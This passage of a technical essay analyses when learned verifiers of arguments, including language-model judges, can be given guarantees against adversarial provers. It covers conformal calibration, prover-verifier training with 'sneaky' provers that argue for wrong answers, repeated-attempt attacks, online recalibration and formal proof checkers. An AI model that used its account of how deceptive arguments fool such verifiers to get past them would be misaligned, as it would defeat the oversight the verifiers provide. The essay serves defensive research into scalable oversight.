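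Whether the guarantee is useful depends on how often some text can fool the verifier completely. With 999 calibration problems and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest worst-case score. If some text can drive the true label's score to its maximum of 1 on 120 of the problems (12%), only 879 scores are below 1, so the threshold is 1 and the verifier always abstains. If such texts exist for only 40 problems (4%), 959 scores are below 1, and so is the threshold. The verifier could still reach verdicts if the threshold were 0.80, but hardly ever if it were 0.999.

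This procedure would probably fail if the calibration set included true claims, because the worst argument for a true claim is one that makes it look false, and a page of nonsense may do that. If half the claims are true and nonsense gets them all rejected with full confidence, at least half of the worst-case scores are 1. But a prover who wants a true claim accepted has no reason to write nonsense. The definitions of completeness and soundness reflect this, since completeness requires only that some prover can get a true claim accepted, while soundness requires that no prover can get a false one accepted.

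The defender can therefore calibrate on false claims alone. For each false claim, Aᵢ is the highest probability of "correct" that any argument can obtain from the verifier. The defender sets the cut-off at the k-th smallest Aᵢ and accepts a claim only if v exceeds it. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most α, whatever the argument. If the prover also chooses the claim, the defender can take the maximum over all wrong answers as well as all arguments. A verifier that some text can fool completely on 12% of the calibration problems then has to reject every claim.

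Both guarantees are still only marginal, so a prover who also chooses the problems can pick the ones on which the verifier fails. Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest form of this the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on errors the model already makes.

The remaining difficulty is computing Tᵢ or Aᵢ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, too many to try. An upper bound would be enough, but the trivial bound of 1 makes the verifier abstain on everything. For images, methods get better bounds by limiting how far the input can move. Those limits don't help when the argument can be any text, and in general the bounds for a learned verifier then become trivial too. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the same difficulty with calibrating on worst-case losses, since evaluating such a loss is itself a certification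 problem.

### What a search for bad arguments can prove

The defender can search for bad arguments by hand or by training a model to write them. Such a search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case score, as do Qian and Xing's attacks on calibration images, but the guarantee requires an upper bound.

A search can therefore show that a verifier is unusable but not that it is safe. If the search raises the true label's score to 1 on 12% of the calibration problems, the threshold for a 10% error rate must be 1. If it succeeds on 4%, a better search might succeed on many more. Suppose arguments that raise the score to 1 exist for 30% of problems. A threshold of 0.80 based on the weaker search would then give at most 70% coverage against a prover that finds all of them.

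Such searches have been misleading in research on images. Gilmer and colleagues note that reporting robustness against an approximate attack gives a bound "in the wrong direction". By their count, three follow-up papers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than first reported. Those defences dealt with small balls around images, where an attacker can follow gradients. The space of arguments is far larger, so a failed search there is even weaker evidence of robustness.

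Prover-verifier training uses such searches to improve the verifier. The prover learns to write convincing arguments and the verifier learns to reject the false ones, with the two taking turns to train. Anil and colleagues analysed when this game leads to a sound verifier by comparing eight orders in which the players choose their strategies and the problem appears. An equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, guarantees a complete and sound protocol only if the verifier commits to its strategy first and sees the problem afterwards. If the prover has to commit first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative, because the verifier would use any information to reject false claims. In conformal prediction, the defender likewise fixes the threshold before the prover writes.

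Anil and colleagues then tested whether training finds such a protocol. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10 × 10 image. It could process only part of the image and depended on the prover's message to locate the sign. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that were right, was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover had a precision of 0 in both tests. The results are strong for a toy task, but Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find.

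Kirchner and colleagues scaled the game up to language models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics. One prover model was rewarded for convincing solutions with right answers in its helpful role and wrong answers in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far. They tested each verifier by training new attackers against it until, in two of the three kinds of attack, wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. At that point, a cut-off high enough to exclude most wrong solutions would also exclude many correct ones.

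The attackers needed more training steps as the rounds went on. Verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the initial one. Verifiers trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. This is good evidence that training makes deception harder, but a defender can't use it to calibrate against attacks that run longer than 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues write that there is "no simple way" to check robustness against all sneaky provers, even within one model family. They also prove a theorem that links equilibrium to soundness, but it assumes a prover that can produce any solution text, and training neural networks isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

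More recent experiments use stronger models but measure averages. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to graduate-level science questions while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. Haiku accepted an unrevised answer on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these answers were correct. On a harder test, the answers accepted in some pairs of models were no more accurate than the rest, or were less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues state that formal soundness doesn't carry over to language models used as they are. The 84.2% was also measured with a prover that was trying to answer correctly, and the figure could be very different with a deceptive one.

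Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, added two tests in which the prover was told to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. But they don't treat that rejection rate as a guarantee, because language-model judges favour some answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, and a prover could exploit this. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a model to act as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known limit that holds for every prover strategy. They derive such limits from the structure of the task, not from calibration data.

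### Length caps, fixed formats and rewriting

A cap on length is one possible budget. It reduces the number of possible arguments, so it can only lower the worst-case scores, but a defender can't feasibly compute those scores by trying every text. Two tokens already allow 2.5 billion arguments per problem, and most interesting claims need longer proofs.

A cap on the argument's length could also supply the missing clean original. The defender treats the problem without an argument as the clean input, and the argument as a limited number of inserted words. If the verdict concerns only the answer, all three assumptions of the threat model then hold, and a certificate based on deleting words applies. Suppose the verifier reads the input many times, and before each reading the defender randomly deletes each word of the argument with probability 99%. A 20-word argument disappears entirely in 82%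 of the readings. If the verifier accepts the claim without an argument 10% of the time, no 20-word argument can raise that rate above 26%.

This limit applies to flawless arguments too, because a certificate that only counts words can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. It protects the verifier from bad arguments only as much as it keeps good ones from informing it. Such a limit suits photographs, because the ideal verdict is the same everywhere in the ball, but a verifier of arguments is useful only if sound ones can change its verdict.

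Fixed formats are more promising. In the task with the hidden plus sign, a 3 × 3 pattern fits into a 10 × 10 image in only 64 places. If the prover could send only one of these positions, the defender could try all 64 and compute the worst case exactly.

Balcan and colleagues show how this can extend to longer arguments. They assume that problems come from a fixed distribution but arguments can be arbitrary, which closely matches worst-argument calibration. Suppose a problem has one approved solution of 20 steps, and the format allows 100 steps at each point. Every faulty solution must first depart from the approved one at some step, which gives 20 × 99 = 1,980 possible first departures. The verifier accepts a solution only if it approves every step, so if it rejects all 1,980 departures, it rejects every faulty solution, however the prover continues.

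This lets the defender count the calibration problems on which the verifier approves at least one departure. Unlike a count from a search, this count can't be lower than the number of problems on which some faulty argument would succeed, so any error is in the safe direction.

The method depends on short lists of possible steps and approved solutions. If a step can be any ten tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible steps. The verifier must also reject sound solutions that aren't on the approved list, because it cannot distinguish them from faulty ones.

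Balcan and colleagues prove that learning a verifier can take far more examples when problems have many correct solutions and the training data show only one, chosen at random, for each. With a million candidate verifiers and error and failure rates of 5%, about 340 problems are enough if every correct solution is available. If only one is shown, a learner that must reject all faulty solutions and accept at least half of the correct ones can need more than 250,000 examples. Some restricted formats avoid this increase. For example, if the verifier only has to learn which of n axioms a proof may use, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n. Rules this strict come close to formal proof checking, where a program judges each step.

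Another reply is to have a model rewrite every argument in a standard form before the verifier reads it. Kim and Lee tested a related idea to reduce what Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax, the loss of accuracy from training a prover to be easy to check. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single prover trained to do both jobs reached only 22.3%, though Kim and Lee think this may partly be because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't measure whether people found the translations easier to check.

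Rewriting may well reduce the tax, but it doesn't provide the missing upper bound. A faithful translator also preserves wrong answers, and the solver answered 43% of the test problems incorrectly. Kim and Lee also trained a translator to argue for wrong answers. It needed more steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, so deception again became harder, but this doesn't establish a limit on it. In a deployed system, the rewriting model would read the prover's text, so a prover could look for wording that makes the model produce a convincing false proof. The defender could rule this out by checking the verifier on everything the rewriting model might write, but only if the possible outputs were few enough to list, as in a fixed format.

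## What can still be guaranteed when the prover is unrestricted?

Without a useful upper bound on how much an arbitrary argument can change a learned verifier's score, a guarantee needs another basis. The defender can assume something about the prover, learn the true answers over time, abstain more often, ignore part of the input, or replace the learned verifier.

| Approach | What the defender needs | What then holds |
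|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on one prover | labelled arguments from a prover that doesn't change | a limited error rate, averaged over claims |
| Recalibrate after every verdict | the true answer each time | the target error rate in the long run, for any sequence |
| Abstain on suspicious inputs | a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and a simple class of rules that contains the right one | few errors in the batch and few rejections of honest inputs |
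| Score only what the prover can't change | a reliable list of such features | ordinary coverage against any prover |
| Use a sound checker | a claim in a form that it can check | false claims pass never, or with a tiny known probability |

### Calibrating on one prover

Most conformal work on language-model judges calibrates on a fixed source of text and does not consider an adversary. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) has a judge compare two answers and return {A}, {B}, or {A, B} when it abstains. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), conformal sets for ratings met the target coverage for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, and wider sets usually went with larger errors.

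Coverage, like ProxC's limit on false approvals, is a share of all cases, so it doesn't limit the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) controls that error rate directly. Its method accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold step by step as long as labelled examples show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate is below the limit. For a 10% limit and 90% confidence, 100 accepted calibration verdicts may include at most 5 errors. On a set of summaries, the method met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and abstained on 44% of the comparisons.

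*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a looser rule that aims to control the average error rate over calibration sets. For a 10% limit, each wrong accepted verdict adds 0.9 to a running total, each right one subtracts 0.1, and the total must end at −1 or lower. This allows 9 errors in 100 accepted verdicts. The measured error rates were 9.7% to 9.9%.

But their theorem appears too strong as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong half the time, regardless of its confidence. In about one calibration set in 1,000, its ten most confident verdicts all happen to be right, and the rule then accepts new verdicts at that level of confidence. Half of these are wrong. The rule accepts nothing with almost all the remaining calibration sets, so half of all the verdicts it accepts are wrong. This problem matters little when more confident verdicts are more often right, as they were in the experiments.

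Confidence becomes a poorer guide when the judge has to pick the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold lowered agreement with people. For one 72-billion-parameter judge, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with 5 candidate answers and 34% with 20. Chance would give 50%. Using conformal prediction to make a shortlist before choosing cut the figure to 4% or less for this judge.

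All these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. A prover breaks this assumption even if it only selects among its usual outputs. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* calibrates a detector of network attacks on randomly altered traffic, with a coverage target of 95%. The researcher then let an attacker try 20 random alterations of each connection and keep the one that damaged the model's score most. Coverage fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another, although every alteration came from the range used in calibration.

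The defender can recalibrate on the new behaviour, but only after seeing it. When Hu and Su calibrated on questions that already included the misleading peer messages, coverage returned to 90%. But the prediction sets grew so much that a system that acts only when the set contains a single answer would have acted on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without the attack. The attacker can also change the messages again after the defender recalibrates.

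### Fifty attempts at one claim

Suppose a defender calibrates on false claims so that an argument from a fixed prover gets one accepted 5% of the time. If the prover can submit 50 arguments for the same false claim, and each independently has a 5% chance, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance. The prover doesn't have to learn anything about the verifier.

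The prover's actual success rate over 50 attempts depends on how the 5% is spread over claims. If 5% of false claims pass with any argument and the rest never pass, 50 attempts succeed no more often than one. Calibrating with one argument per claim gives 5% however the passes are spread, so the defender can't tell from that number alone how much repeated attempts help the prover.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what repeated attempts do when an honest but fallible solver submits answers until the verifier accepts one. If a fraction p of the solver's answers are right, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the probability that the accepted answer is right approaches

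τp / ( τp + f(1 − p) )

as the number of attempts grows. With τ = 90% and f = 5%, this ceiling is 82% on a problem that the solver gets right 20% of the time, and 27% on one that it gets right 2% of the time. For a false claim p is zero, so every acceptance is an error.

False acceptances are therefore more common on hard problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language-model judges rejected only 24% and 13% of that last group. By the calculations in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the best number of attempts is zero if a false acceptance does enough harm.

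Having the verifier read each argument several times and take a majority vote doesn't reliably help. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that independent repeated checks of the same answer can make a sound verifier more reliable, but notes that this result doesn't cover drawing new answers, and that a learned judge needs a separate argument for its soundness. A majority of nine independent readings accepts a false argument 10% of the time if the judge accepts it on 30% of readings, but 73% of the time if the judge accepts it on 60%. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting lowered the maximum achievable precision on those problems, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

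A defender who can count attempts can divide the allowed error rate by the number of attempts. Keeping the total at most 5% over 50 attempts requires a rate of 0.1% per attempt, and so at least 999 false claims for calibration. Alternatively, the defender can have the prover write 50 arguments for each calibration claim and calibrate on the highest score among them. Those scores are exchangeable with the highest of 50 scores at test time, so the guarantee covers a prover that picks its strongest argument. It doesn't cover a prover that rewrites its arguments after each rejection, unless the prover could also do so during calibration.

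### Recalibrating after every verdict

Online conformal prediction makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate behind the threshold after each round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set in round t missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which raises the threshold and enlarges the next sets. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005.

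For every sequence of inputs and labels, the share of misses after T rounds then satisfies

| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on αₜ staying within a bounded range. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every label, so the next round can't be a miss and αₜ rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and αₜ falls. A large enough excess of misses would push αₜ out of this range, so the excess must be limited.

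If α₁ is also 0.1, the right-hand side after 10,000 rounds is 0.905/50, or about 0.018, so the share of misses must lie between 8.2% and 11.8%, even against an adversary who knows everything about the method. After 1,000 rounds the upper limit is 28%, and after 100 rounds the formula gives no limit.

A useless strategy meets the same standard. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a program could achieve 90% coverage by returning every label in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10%, but its sets would contain no information.

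A prover that can fool the verifier whenever the verifier gives a verdict can force the method of Gibbs and Candès into a similar pattern. If αₜ starts at 0.1, 23 consecutive misses bring it below zero. The verifier then abstains until αₜ climbs back above zero, gives another wrong verdict, and abstains again. In the long run it abstains about 90% of the time and is wrong about 10% of the time, so coverage matches the promised level even though every verdict is wrong.

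Bastani and colleagues rule out the useless strategy of alternating between full and empty sets. They require coverage to approach the target separately for the rounds that used each threshold and for each group of inputs that the user lists in advance. Alternating fails because full sets always cover and empty sets never do. For a group with n rounds, the permitted deviation from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 rounds, it is on the order of 10 percentage points before constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee is weakest for rare kinds of input.

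Both methods need the true label after every round. In one test, Gibbs and Candès forecast stock volatility, which can be observed afterwards from market data. Their method maintained its coverage through the 2008 financial crisis on a stock where a fixed threshold failed. But people want a verifier of arguments mainly for claims they can't easily settle themselves. If an expert has to settle every claim afterwards, the verifier saves time but no expert labour.

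A prover can also concentrate the permitted errors on the few claims where they do the most harm and argue honestly on the routine ones. A 10% error rate allows about 1,000 wrong verdicts in 10,000. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods, but they weaken when the data change quickly, and an adversary can change the data at every round.

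### Abstaining on a batch of arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows test inputs that have no connection to the training data. Its method also abstains when it can't give a reliable answer, though it isn't a form of conformal prediction.

The learner gets n labelled training examples from some distribution and fits a classifier h. A second set of n inputs comes from the same distribution, and an adversary who knows h and the training data replaces as many of them as it likes with anything at all. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels and decides which inputs to reject. The theorem assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It defines

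ε* = √( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, two bounds then hold for every test set the adversary could submit. Accepted inputs with wrong labels make up at most a fraction ε* of the test set, and the final rule would reject at most a fraction ε* of the original, unaltered inputs.

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that could expose an error:

1. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε* of the test set, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
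2. If such a rule exists, reject every input on which it disagrees with h, and search again.
3. If none exists, stop and label the remaining inputs with h.

The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on too many of the remaining test inputs, the search would find the correct rule or another that disagrees with h as much, so the algorithm wouldn't stop. The algorithm rejects few honest inputs because it never rejects a training example, and honest inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.

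The unlabelled test set is essential because an adversary who finds one input that h gets wrong can submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look ordinary until the defender examines them together and sees a suspicious cluster. The defender therefore has to collect a large batch of arguments before giving any verdict, or revisit earlier verdicts.

For an ε* of 5%, the formula requires about 145,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs when d = 10, and about 37 trillion of each when d = 1 billion. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so the theorem requires too much data to be applied to a language model used as a verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better for every class. Their experiments used handwritten letters.

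Even with enough data, the limit on errors applies only to the batch as a whole. If a deceptive prover wrote 10% of the arguments and ε* is 5%, half of its arguments could still get wrong verdicts. The theorem also doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects, so a sound argument in an unfamiliar style has no guarantee against rejection. Finally, the theorem assumes that the class contains a rule that labels every argument correctly. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of examples, the guaranteed total of errors and rejections can't in general be much lower than on the order of 10%.

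### Scoring only what the prover can't change

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection* gives a short proof that an attack can't change the prediction set if the score depends only on features that stay the same for every input the attacker could make from the original. Ordinary coverage then holds with no allowance for the attack, even if the attacker knows the threshold and the true label.

Deleting the features that the attacker sets directly isn't enough, because other features may depend on them. For example, an attacker who controls the number of packets in a connection also controls the packet rate. The researcher looked for such dependencies by altering the controllable features at random and recording what else changed. This method can miss dependencies that appear only under alterations the researcher didn't try.

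The researcher tested the same coverage-reducing attack on a dataset of traffic from connected devices. With all features, accuracy on clean traffic was above 99%, but coverage under attack was below 1%. With only the unaffected features, none of 180 attempts changed the model's input or coverage, but accuracy on clean traffic fell to between 86% and 92%. When the researcher removed only the directly controlled features and kept the dependent ones, the attack reduced coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

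One of the five features the restricted model used was connection duration, which a real attacker could probably influence. The proof is exact, but it applies only if the list of unchangeable features is right.

A prover controls every word of its argument, so a score it can't change has to ignore the argument. The verifier would read the problem, form its own conformal set of answers, and accept a claimed answer only if it is the only one in the set. The argument then can't cause errors, but it also can't help with problems the verifier couldn't solve alone. The equivalent in Hu and Su's experiment is to hide the peers' messages from the model, which then keeps its calibrated 90% coverage.

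This guarantee no longer holds if the verifier uses the argument only to find evidence, such as a source the prover cites. The prover can't edit the source, but it can choose one that misleads.

### Checkers that are sound for every input

A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly, no text can make it accept a false statement. This holds however many attempts the prover makes, because there is no acceptable proof of a false statement to find. The guarantee requires no calibration set and no assumptions about the prover.

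Interactive proofs allow a small probability of error but limit it for every false claim and every prover. A classic test for matrix multiplication gives the same kind of guarantee. A prover claims that the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B is C. The verifier draws a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about three million multiplications instead of the billion that the standard method needs for the full product. If an entry of C is wrong, flipping the entry of r that multiplies it changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so at most one of the two versions of r can pass the check. A wrong C therefore passes one check with probability at most one half, and twenty independent checks with probability below one in a million.

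The verifier has to draw r after the prover has fixed C, much as the defender in randomized smoothing has to draw its noise after the attacker has chosen an input. A prover that tries 50 wrong matrices, each against fresh vectors, succeeds with probability below 1 in 20,000. Against the calibrated verifier with a 5% error rate, the probability was 92%. The matrix check does better because it has a mathematical bound on its error for each claim, while calibration measures the average error over the claims and arguments that the defender happened to collect.

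Formal checking now works for very large proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found and released the proof, using the company's AI, Claude, to find it.

The checker establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the claim someone had in mind. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. If the formal statement represents balances as natural numbers, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true of any software, including a program that lets customers overdraw. A statement is also empty if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion can then be proved from them.

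It therefore matters who writes the formal statement. If the defender writes it before the prover starts, the prover can only prove it or fail. If the prover writes it, someone has to check that it matches the intended claim, and a learned model doing this check can be fooled like any other learned verifier. A person can do the check instead. The statement is usually much shorter than its proof, but the person also has to read the definitions it relies on.

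The checker's program and the axioms it accepts also have to be right. A prover that may add axioms can assume the conclusion. Defenders reduce these risks by keeping the core program small, listing the axioms a proof uses, and running a second, independently written checker.

Because the checker is strict, it rejects even a correct argument in ordinary language until someone turns it into a formal proof, so a rejection doesn't mean that the claim is false. Many claims also depend on facts outside mathematics. A checker can confirm that a dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but not that the scale was accurate or that the formula suits the patient.
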